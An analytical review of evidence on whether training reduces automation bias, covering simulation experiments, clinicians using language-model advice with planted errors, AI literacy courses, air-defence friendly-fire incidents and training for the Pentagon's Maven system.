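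About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They either failed to take in what they saw or explained it away. A trainer who records only whether operators open the right screens would miss these mistakes.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This fits the result on wrong diagnoses. For missed faults, it is true only if "prevented" means eliminated rather than reduced. Practice with failures cut the share of students who overlooked the first one by three-quarters, to 18%, and a reduction of that size would be useful in a hospital.

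Practice with failures could also make people trust an aid too little. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than its correct advice did. An instructor who presents a dozen failures in an hour might therefore produce operators who distrust a good system. The spacecraft experiment offers little help in judging this risk, because its main measures show how much people checked and whether they caught the aid's errors, but not whether they rejected correct diagnoses. A measure of appropriate reliance would have to include those rejections.

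Extra checking also takes time. Students who had encountered failures looked at about a third more readings per minute when the aid was silent and nothing was wrong. In the simulation this took only a few clicks, but a nurse who examined a third more of the patients who had no alerts would have less time for other work.

### Telling people the limits first

A statement of a system's limits is the easiest kind of training to provide, since it can fit on one page. All the spacecraft students heard that the aid could fail, but 80% of those who heard nothing more missed the first failure. However, the warning was very general and did not cover what the aid was bad at.

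*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) reports two experiments in which people rode in a simulated automated car and rated their trust in it several times along the way. Trust fell after the car malfunctioned and recovered as the drive continued without further errors. In the second experiment, some people received fuller information about the system beforehand, and their trust did not fall after the malfunction.

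Both findings may be right. Telling people about a system's limits may do little to make them watchful before a failure but may stop them from overreacting to one. That would help a hospital where nurses give up on an alert after a few bad experiences. But Kraus and colleagues measured trust by asking people, and steady trust is desirable only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. A driver whose trust survives a malfunction might be well informed or too relaxed about the next one. The driving system is also only loosely comparable to an alert, as the driver-assistance features were.

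Lee and colleagues give a detailed example of what such information could look like for health professionals, but no comparable study has tested its effects. They showed their interviewees a three-part tutorial on stroke rehabilitation. The first part described the clinical problem, which is that between appointments therapists have few measurements of how well a patient moves. The second covered the system's inputs, outputs, data and accuracy. The third gave three kinds of explanation for a single assessment: the measurements that counted most, what would have to change for the assessment to come out differently, and similar patients.

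Besides trying the system out, the interviewees wanted to adjust it by giving feedback over repeated trials. The researchers had no untrained group and did not set out to measure reliance. They list measuring how well people understand an AI system as an unsolved problem, so a hospital that adopted the whole tutorial would still have no ready-made test of whether its staff understood the system.

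### Practice when there is no clear right answer

All the lessons so far depend on somebody knowing which recommendations were wrong. In child-welfare screening, a worker reads a report of possible abuse or neglect and decides whether the agency should investigate, sometimes using a risk score from software. As with the sepsis score, the software predicts something slightly different from what the worker has to decide.

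In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) proposed that training in such work should instead aim to have people weigh the score against information the software doesn't have. In a randomised online experiment, novices practised on a quick series of screening cases, each with a risk score and a written account of the report. The software had not used the written accounts. With practice, the novices came to disagree with the score in much the same pattern as experienced workers do. Their explanations showed that they used the written accounts to decide when the score was misleading.

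The sepsis nurse needs the same skill for the patient who took paracetamol at home. The experiment suggests that people can learn it fairly quickly through practice. This is encouraging because nobody has to measure an error pattern first.

However, experienced workers may share a blind spot, such as a prejudice that also affects the written reports. A novice who learns to override the score because a caller sounded convincing could match her senior colleagues perfectly and still do worse than the software. An agency that trained people this way would still need an outside check, such as a review of what later happened to screened-out families.

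### How it works, where it errs, and time on the job

A trainer with one hour has to choose between explaining how the system works and teaching where it goes wrong. Mozannar and colleagues come closest to separating the effects of the two. Everyone in their study read the card about the AI's inputs and training images, which also gave some accuracy figures by type of image. The traffic-light result therefore shows what lessons about particular groups of images added to the card, but not what the card contributed. The spacecraft study has the same limit, because all the students learned how the system worked before they received different training.

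A cleaner experiment would have four groups. One would learn how the system works, another its error pattern, and a third half of each, while the fourth would spend the same hour on unrelated practice. The test should include some kinds of error that the lessons didn't mention. If knowing the inputs helps people anticipate unlisted errors, the first group should do best on those, even if the second does best overall.

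The case for training in advance also depends on whether it works better than the same amount of time on the job, and there is less evidence on this. In the traffic-light experiment, people who practised with feedback but no descriptions did nearly as well as those who had full lessons. Their practice was somewhat like learning at work, except that they found out immediately whether every answer was right. An image analyst who learns the outcome of a fifth of her cases, days later, would improve much more slowly.

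A fair trial would give one group an hour of lessons and let the other spend that hour on live work, with whatever feedback the work normally provides. It would have to count mistakes during that hour as well as afterwards. In the spacecraft experiment, the groups looked equally good by the second missed fault, so a researcher who started counting there would have concluded that practice with failures did not help.

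### Participants, delays and simulated systems

Mozannar and colleagues recruited their participants online and paid them three dollars for every 20 images. The other main evidence comes from engineering students. Raees and Papangelis warn that online workers, though convenient, may produce misleading results if they put in little effort, and may not represent people who do complex tasks for a living. Mozannar and colleagues used attention checks to guard against careless answers, but these checks couldn't make up for a lack of professional knowledge, such as a nurse's.

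The choice of participants matters more here than in most experiments, because the method bases the lessons on the habits of the people it first observes. An experienced nurse may already allow for lung disease but be misled by something else. Lessons based on the mistakes of online workers or student nurses could spend her hour of training on errors she doesn't make. A hospital would need to record its own nurses' judgements with and without the software, which would take some of the time the lessons were supposed to save.

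The tests also came soon after the training. People judged the traffic lights in the same session as their lessons, and the spacecraft students took their test on the day they practised with the aid. Only the 45 people who returned after a week had a longer gap, and the differences in trust that their training had produced disappeared during the test. These results don't show that a nurse would remember an error pattern six months later.

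The spacecraft students also met a fault about every seven minutes, and the aid failed on three of the 14 faults. A real system might go wrong once in several weeks, by which time an operator may have stopped checking. Because the experimenters scripted the failures and didn't tie them to any kind of case, the students could learn to check more often but not which cases to check. The traffic-light study could test whether people learn which cases to check, because it used a real model with real errors, but its participants had nothing else to do while they looked at each image.

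## Whether general education about AI improves reliance

Each lesson in those experiments covered one system. An employer could instead give staff a general course on AI that covers how developers fit models to data, why models make mistakes and why people tend to over-rely on them. This is an obvious response to the AI Act's softened literacy duty, because the payroll office and the emergency department can take the same course.

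### What could carry over from a general course

A general course can't teach a nurse that her hospital's sepsis alerts are especially unreliable for patients with flare-ups of chronic lung disease, because that is specific to one model in one hospital. If she remembers only that AI can be wrong, she may become more sceptical of the alerts without getting better at judging which ones to trust.

The course could still help her indirectly. Someone who has practised the base-rate calculation can do it for any alert, and someone who knows that a model's quality depends on the past cases it learned from will think to ask whose cases they were. This knowledge would still apply after a software update, whereas a memorised error pattern might not. But it improves her decisions only if somebody can answer her questions, and there is probably nobody who can at three in the morning.

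General courses also take time. One course for physicians lasted 20 hours, which is enough for one-hour lessons on 20 different systems, more than most nurses use.

Lessons may not carry over very far. In the spacecraft simulation, practice with faults the aid had missed did not even help students catch the same aid's wrong diagnoses. General principles might carry over better than the handful of failures those students learned from, but a nurse would have to apply them to a system her teacher may never have mentioned.

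The effect of a general course also depends largely on which kind of AI it covers. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, experiments on reliance have typically used models that choose a label, such as "sepsis" or "no sepsis". The most recently studied courses mainly cover language models. A nurse who has learned to check a chatbot's text for invented references can't use that skill on a risk score, which has no references.

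### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point, who had received military training and the basic education in working with AI that West Point gives all its cadets. It compares them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. To match the cadets, the researchers selected these 702 from a larger survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), choosing only people who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

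Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They practised five times without a time limit and learned each time whether they were right. In the ten test rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to look, and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds an adviser then offered an identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The experimenters chose at random whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether to describe it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

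The main comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to work out the answer themselves.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516 rounds) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592 rounds) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
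| Changed answer, adviser "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The last two rows include human advisers as well as AI.

The figures for following wrong advice are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for some differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

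The almost identical figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them readier to accept correct advice. But the measure appears to count everyone who kept their answer after receiving correct advice, including people who already agreed with it. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which should give about 524 rounds for the cadets and 1,560 for the public. The analysis has 516 and 1,592, and these totals would be much smaller if it included only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer.

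This could hide a real difference, because the cadets were better at the task and would have agreed with correct advice more often. If half of the rounds had correct advice and first answers were as accurate as during practice, about 199 of the cadets' 229 "rejections" would have been agreements. The cadets would then have refused correct advice in 30 of 59 disagreements, or about half, and the public in 304 of 382, or about 80%. These figures are rough, because first answers were probably less accurate under time pressure than during practice, but the cadets may have been better at accepting correct advice too.

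The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as tested as for one described as still in testing, while the public switched at nearly the same rate for both. The exact rates are uncertain, because a summary table in the same paper lists overall switching rates about twice as high, at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public.

A general course could plausibly teach operators the sensible habit of asking how well a system has been tested. But that habit couldn't have improved the cadets' answers here, because the experimenters made the "tested" adviser no more accurate than the other one.

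### Other explanations for the cadets' results

The cadets might have resisted wrong advice just as well before their first class on AI. They were not randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students, and only 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit. The cadets were also 72% male, compared with 43% of the public sample.

They were also much better at identifying aircraft. The public got 52% right in the practice rounds, barely better than chance with two possible answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of what the researchers call automation bias may have been reasonable. In the full survey of 9,000 people, Horowitz and Kahn found that those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

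The gap between cadets and the public remained after the West Point researchers adjusted for practice scores. But those scores were based on five yes-or-no answers, a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment removed only part of the difference in skill between the groups.

The same analysis also gives a reason to doubt that knowledge of AI explains the gap. The cadets did know more about AI, with 14% answering both questions in a short quiz correctly, compared with 0.3% in the full public survey. But after the researchers controlled for group, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. If general knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, better-informed people within each group should also have done better. The analysis covered only 870 rounds, so it could have missed a modest effect.

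Another problem is that chatbots came into wide use in the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues think this matters little, since identifying aircraft requires no technical knowledge and most people still know little about AI. But people who have spent three years watching chatbots make mistakes might be warier of any AI advice. The cadets were warier in one respect, as more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. This difference could be due to the cadets' education, the later date or both.

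Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused the difference. West Point could get much stronger evidence by testing cadets when they arrive and again after their AI classes, along with similar students who take no such classes.

### Does a little knowledge make people rely on AI more?

A short course might even make reliance worse. Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to rely on it too much, and people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as they should. They drew on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people with little knowledge of a subject often overestimate how well they understand it.

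To test this, they gave their 9,000 respondents AI background scores between 0 and 1. Familiarity with AI, such as having read about it in the news, made up 40% of the score. Experience, such as programming or using AI applications, made up another 40%. The remaining 20% came from the two-question quiz, which was so hard that only 25 people got both questions right.

After adjusting for other characteristics, they estimated a 20% chance that people with the lowest background score would change their answer after AI advice. This rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. The three components gave curves of a similar shape:

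| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Overall background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

It is less clear how much knowledge puts someone at the peak. In the unadjusted averages, switching peaks near the mean score of about 0.22 and declines beyond about 0.31. The adjusted curve peaks later. In that model, the part of the log-odds of switching that depends on the background score *b* is

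1.289*b* − 1.547*b*²

which is greatest when *b* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of respondents scored below 0.31. According to the adjusted curve, then, most people are still on the rising part, while the unadjusted averages suggest that the average person is already at the top.

The fall at the upper end is also less certain than it looks. The 16% seems to be the same formula's result for a score of 1, which nobody reached. For the highest actual score, 0.86, the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background in AI.

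A bigger difficulty is that the measure counts both people who corrected an error and people who abandoned a right answer. One result suggests that AI background helped. Among people who had done badly in practice and then received a correct suggestion from the algorithm, accuracy rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Those with more background made better use of correct advice, but this doesn't show that they could resist wrong advice.

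Horowitz and Kahn also measured people's background rather than assigning it. People who write programs or follow AI news differ from other people in many ways, and reading about AI in the news is very different from taking a course. The curve therefore doesn't show how a course would affect a nurse.

Some evidence also suggests that overconfidence does not fade with knowledge. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research in which people who worked on a task with AI scored three points better than a comparison population but overestimated their own performance by four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately, and the usual Dunning–Kruger pattern disappeared.

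Expertise also doesn't guarantee that people will use a warning. In the online experiment reported in *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people followed wrong recommendations even when they could usually do the task alone, had information showing that the system's confidence was very low, and had the expertise to understand that information. But they rejected wrong recommendations more often than correct ones, so they were not following the system blindly.

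### Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write requests for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

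Three graders, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians with unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9% and those with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians with planted errors also named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

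These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If scores on those cases were unaffected, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the gap may have been larger among those who did.

The trial's title attributes this to automation bias, but some of the gap would probably have appeared even if nobody had followed the wrong advice. A physician who spotted and ignored all three errors still had to solve those cases alone, while physicians in the other group had sound advice on all six.

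An earlier trial suggests that losing this help could matter a lot. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also from Pakistan, physicians who had taken AI training scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with only conventional resources. Suppose a physician in the planted-error trial scored 84.9% on the three sound cases and 42.6% on the other three. The average would be about 64%, lower than the 73.3% that the physicians achieved. This comparison is only rough, because the two trials had different participants and perhaps cases of different difficulty. A third group in the planted-error trial, with no language model, would have shown how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much from the lack of good advice.

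In the trial, physicians who had 20 hours of general training still depended on the quality of the advice. Those given wrong recommendations could not detect and replace them well enough to match colleagues given sound ones, even though the course had explicitly covered critical evaluation and they had conventional resources to check against.

The study can't show whether the course helped, because every physician took it. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, the course prevented almost half of the loss. If they would have lost 14, as the trained physicians did, it made no difference. If they would have lost only five, the course did harm, perhaps by making physicians more confident in their use of the tool.

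Comparing the earlier Pakistani trial with one from the United States doesn't isolate the effect of the course either. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve American physicians' reasoning, whereas the trained physicians in Pakistan improved by 27.5 points after adjustment. But the physicians also worked in different countries and may have differed in how well they diagnosed without help, which affects how much they had to gain.

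The trained physicians in the earlier trial also failed to use some good advice. The language model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who could consult it. So even after a course, people may lose accuracy when advice is wrong and fail to benefit fully when it is right.

### Adding help at the moment of use

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested whether on-screen information could help physicians who had already taken AI training. The 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average of three other language models' assessments.

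Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The course had evidently left room for improvement, and information about individual recommendations may have supplied something that general training could not. But the trial tested both kinds of information together, so it's unclear which one helped.

The traffic light resembles Hill and Blair's cross-checking proposal, except that physicians still see recommendations on which the models disagree. It would also fail where the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's output, so they were probably easier for other models to catch than errors a language model makes by itself.

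This trial had no untrained group either, so it is unclear whether physicians who had never taken a course would have gained just as much from the ratings or misunderstood them.

### Trials of the teaching itself

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested whether general teaching about AI changes reliance among students in their final years of secondary school. They randomly chose some of the students to read a text on how ChatGPT works, what its limitations are and how to use it properly. All the students then solved mathematical puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

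The students followed wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary, students who had read the text also ignored correct recommendations more often. The hypothetical nurse did better with a general warning, since she at least followed fewer false alerts.

A short text is very little teaching, so its failure is weak evidence about a 20-hour course. Students working on the puzzles, like the people in the exam-question experiment, may also have had little to check a doubtful answer against.

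A longer lesson has had more encouraging results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop improved how pupils managed their use of a language model in a science task. According to AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, 76 pupils in France attended the workshop, which covered how language models work and why they fail, and 40 did not. AI for Education provides this kind of training, so it has an interest in favourable results. Managing a chatbot well is also a broader skill than judging a single recommendation, because it includes deciding what to ask and when to ask again.

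Teachers can also combine general teaching with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. For a nurse, the equivalent would be a short general lesson followed by practice on old cases from her hospital's sepsis software. If this worked, the hospital still wouldn't know whether the practice would have worked as well without the lesson.

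None of these trials randomly assigned a general AI course to working professionals. Such a trial would need only about 180 responses to wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 18% to 8% in how often people follow wrong advice, which is roughly the gap between the public and the cadets. This figure assumes that the responses are independent. Each participant could supply several, but one person's responses tend to be similar, so the trial would need somewhat more than 180 per group.

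The trial would also need to include correct advice, to show whether the course helped people tell good advice from bad or only made them more sceptical. It should use at least two systems, such as a chatbot and a sepsis score, and the course should mention only one of them. If trained nurses did better with the chatbot but not with the sepsis score, they would still need a separate lesson on the score.

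## How armed forces have trained operators: air defence and Maven

The West Point cadets had learned about AI in general, but armed forces also train people on particular systems. Air defence crews have trained on automated weapons for decades, and they do the kind of fast work for which Miller recommends teaching people beforehand. Even so, a trained American crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and others shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Their mistakes give some idea of what their training lacked.

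Kahn and colleagues compared the systems these crews used in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which they wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The US Army's Patriot fires from the ground, and the US Navy's Aegis from warships. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, and both let the crew choose how much to leave to the software:

| What the software does | Patriot | Aegis |
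|---|---|---|
| Labels a track as friendly, unknown or hostile | Automatic identification mode | Identification rules that the crew can switch on |
| Points out threats, and the crew decides whether to fire | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM |
| Fires at threats that meet set conditions, unless the crew stops it | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special |

The middle row is decision support. In the bottom row, the crew can only veto what the software is about to do.

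### How Patriot crews came to fire on friendly aircraft

Patriot labels a track using its position and speed, the electronic signals it gives off, and its reply to an identification signal. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that sends the correct reply, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). If that equipment fails, a friendly aircraft doesn't reply and can look like an enemy.

Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the third, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system, so it has little bearing on how Patriot crews treat recommendations. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so an operator saw the wrong label and approved the shot. Approving it was an error of commission, like that of the nurse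 who accepts a false alert.

The Army had encouraged crews to leave most of the work to the software. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default mode and warned that the time to decide about a ballistic missile was "very limited". If the software mislabels an aircraft as a missile, the crew will think it has just as little time, which can discourage it from checking the label.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It concluded that a series of human and machine failures had caused the deaths, and that the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly suited to the mission. Even well-trained crews would have had to use that equipment and follow those protocols.

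### Drill and understanding

Kahn and colleagues report that critics of the Army's air defence training thought it relied too much on "rote drills" and gave too little practice in judgement. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied Patriot crews after the shootdowns and argued for training that builds expertise. Crews had also learned to react fast and trust the system, which had done well in the 1991 Gulf War. One researcher concluded that a semi-automatic system becomes fully automatic in practice when its staff are inadequately trained.

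Drills are still useful, because a crew that has rehearsed its response repeatedly will probably handle a real missile better than one that stops to discuss the label. But a crew can rehearse the response without ever practising how to decide whether the label is right. If every track in the drills is labelled correctly, the crew is in the same position as the engineering students whose spacecraft aid worked perfectly during practice. Most of those students missed the aid's first failure.

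A drilled response could also go wrong because of the base rate, which here means how common enemy missiles are relative to friendly flights. Suppose the software labels every enemy missile correctly but mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. If friendly aircraft make 40,000 flights past the batteries in each of two wars, the software makes about four such mistakes in each. If the enemy fires 400 missiles in the first war and 10 in the second, about 4 of 404 missile labels are wrong in the first and about 4 of 14 in the second.

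| | 400 enemy missiles | 10 enemy missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct missile labels | 400 | 10 |
| Friendly aircraft labelled as missiles | 4 | 4 |
| Share of missile labels that are wrong | 4 of 404 (1%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |

The software is equally accurate in both wars, but if a crew kept its habits from the first, almost three in ten of the aircraft it fired at in the second would be friendly. Success in an earlier war is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust a label in the next one, unless someone redoes the calculation for the new war.

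An operator who knew the 29% figure might still have to fire, because a real missile could kill far more people than are aboard one aircraft. Such knowledge helps the operator only if it comes with a quick check, such as whether the track is on a route that friendly aircraft use. It may be more useful to the commander, who chooses the mode before any track appears and has time to think. An army that trains only console operators could easily overlook the commander's need for this knowledge.

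### What the Navy taught its crews

According to Kahn and colleagues, the Navy prefers people to make the decisions. Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify each track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode.

In a 1991 training manual, the Navy also warned sailors that IFF might not be working properly, and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to a contact that gave no reply. This is much better than a general warning that the system makes mistakes, because sailors learn what can fail and what check to make.

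But under the manual, if time was short and the right reply still hadn't come, sailors had to assume that the contact was an enemy, even though they had just learned that silence might mean only a broken transponder. The Navy may have judged this the lesser risk for a ship that one missile could cripple. Still, knowing about faulty equipment no longer helped sailors protect friendly aircraft when the crew was most hurried.

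The contrast with the Army is also only partial. The same manual urged sailors to keep training until their actions became "almost second nature", which sounds much like drill. The Navy seems to have taught both drill and doubt, but the manual doesn't show how much time instructors spent on each.

### The Vincennes

In 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that the ship's Aegis software correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier.

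The crew did not over-rely on Aegis, since trusting its altitude reading would have counted strongly against an attack. It would also be misleading to say that they rejected its information. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information, which fits Sperry's account of the officer who had not checked his read-out. Algorithm aversion would require someone to have read the altitude and dismissed it because it came from a computer. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that Aegis had worked as designed and thought that stress might have led the crew to distort the data to fit the attack they expected.

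Kahn and colleagues conclude from the Vincennes shootdown that people who have learned to be sceptical of a system can still misread it. This is probably true, but the Vincennes is weak evidence for it. The manual with the warning about IFF dates from three years after the shootdown, so it isn't evidence of what the crew had learned.

On these accounts the software made no error, so a lesson on its error pattern would not have prevented this accident. The crew needed the habit of reading the altitude from the screen before reporting it, and someone to notice when a colleague's report didn't match. Training of the kind that Entin and Serfaty gave naval teams, with practice under stress, is much closer to what the crew needed than an explanation of how Aegis labels tracks. Premise 1 is about knowing what a recommendation is based on, which doesn't help an operator who hasn't taken in the recommendation.

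### What a handful of accidents can't settle

Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's training, doctrine and procedures can make its operators more or less prone to automation bias. Their comparison of the two services makes this plausible, but it does not show that the Army's drill caused its errors. No similar group of Patriot crews went to war with different training, and the services differed in other ways. A ship and a ground battery have different numbers of people to check a track, different displays and different friendly air traffic overhead. The accidents also happened 15 years apart in very different conflicts.

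There are also too few accidents to compare the services. The Army had two shootdowns and the Navy one, and without knowing how many tracks each service's crews handled, nobody can say which made mistakes more often. The measures of appropriate reliance described earlier require both wrong decisions to follow the software and right decisions to refuse. The public record contains the first but few of the second, because an operator who correctly refuses to fire on a wrongly labelled aircraft may leave no trace outside the unit's logs.

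A long run without accidents after 2003 would not show that better training was responsible if the Army had changed its software, doctrine and staffing at the same time. The effects of doctrine are especially hard to separate from those of training. A crew might learn when to doubt a label but then fight with the system in automatic mode, where it has hardly any chance to use what it learned.

Armed forces could use simulators to test whether drills in which a few labels are wrong prepare crews better than the usual drills. They could randomly assign crews to one kind of drill or the other, then test both groups on new scenarios. They would need to count both the missiles each group let through and the friendly aircraft it fired at.

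### What Maven recommends, and how quickly it spread

The Pentagon has recently given AI recommendations to far more people than have ever operated a Patriot console. Its Maven Smart System began in 2017 as a project to analyse drone video with machine learning. The technology company Palantir later built it into a platform that combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intelligence reports and other data on one screen. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), the software draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. It also recommends weapons for each target.

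CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports, citing military and industry sources, that Maven users can question the data in plain English through Claude, a language model from Anthropic. An operator may therefore get both a label from an image classifier and a paragraph from a language model, which go wrong in different ways, as the sepsis examples showed.

Use of Maven grew quickly in 2026, partly because of the war with Iran (the Pentagon's Operation Epic Fury). James Mazol, a senior official, said that about 50,000 people used it in January and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware gives a lower figure from earlier in the year, just over 20,000 active users. The two sources may be counting different things, such as accounts and regular users.

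The US Marine Corps' first Maven licence, in August 2025, covered certain units on one classified network. Every command has been able to get accounts since 1 October 2026, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026). Military Times' *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026) reports that all Marine units have had to report their operations through a Maven application since July.

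Most of Maven's 100,000 users probably don't choose targets. A Marine who files a situation report in Maven is using it as an office program, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) lists further uses that officials described to reporters, in logistics, force readiness and budgeting. The number of users who need to know when a yellow box is likely to be wrong is therefore much smaller, but nobody has published it.

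### What Maven users learn

The Army describes its courses in some detail. DVIDS's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026), from the US military's public news service, lists three:

- a two-hour overview for senior leaders
- a six-hour course for basic operators
- a 40-hour course for "builders", who make applications for their units.

There is also a manual with 70 tutorial videos, and an AI chatbot that answers questions about standard procedures. The Army is preparing a ten-day advanced course for builders.

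In June 2026, instructors took the operator and builder courses to Puerto Rico for the 166th Regional Support Group, which was about to deploy and had no immediate access to Maven. Its commander considered fast training essential so that operators would know the system before they deployed. Twelve soldiers learned to map and layer data and to turn raw data into applications, and they helped design a display for battle drills with simulated data. The instructors also copied the displays of the unit that the 166th was going to replace, which the Army says put the 166th months ahead of schedule.

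The published description of the operator course concentrates on maps and layers of data. DVIDS's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (2026) describes a related course for instructors, which covers how to import, transform and display data. Neither description mentions teaching how often the software mislabels objects, what kinds of object it confuses, or how to check a recommended target. If the courses leave this out, they resemble Duke's training for its sepsis nurses, which concentrated on the application and the workflow.

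However, public news stories may not cover everything that users are taught. The Marine Corps keeps its orientation videos and training hub on a classified network, according to its *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps*. Error rates for target recognition would be useful to an enemy, so an armed force has good reason to teach them only in secret. Intelligence analysts who work on targets may also get very different training from a support group in Puerto Rico. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these descriptions whether Maven's users have the understanding that the Political Declaration calls for.

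Training so many people is also difficult. If a visiting team trained 12 soldiers a week, it would take more than 4,000 visits to reach 50,000 new users. Larger classes and videos would greatly reduce that number, and the Army is also training instructors who can then teach others. Mackall (2026), in *JMRC Trains World-Class OC/Ts*, reports that in Germany, for example, the staff who run exercises for visiting units have been learning Maven so that they can help units that don't know it. Those units will learn partly on the job, but during an exercise, where a wrong label won't get anyone killed.

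### What exercises and operations have taught

Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps worked with technology companies to develop Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*. The most often quoted result comes from a summary of that work in CSET's *The Maven Smart System and the Future of Military AI* (2024), which says the corps could target artillery as efficiently as the best unit in recent American history, with 2,000 fewer people.

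Officials mostly describe Maven's success in terms of speed. During an exercise in Morocco in 2026, Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News that his team had made a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target in that drill. Officials say Maven helped American forces identify and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran and 13,000 in 38 days.

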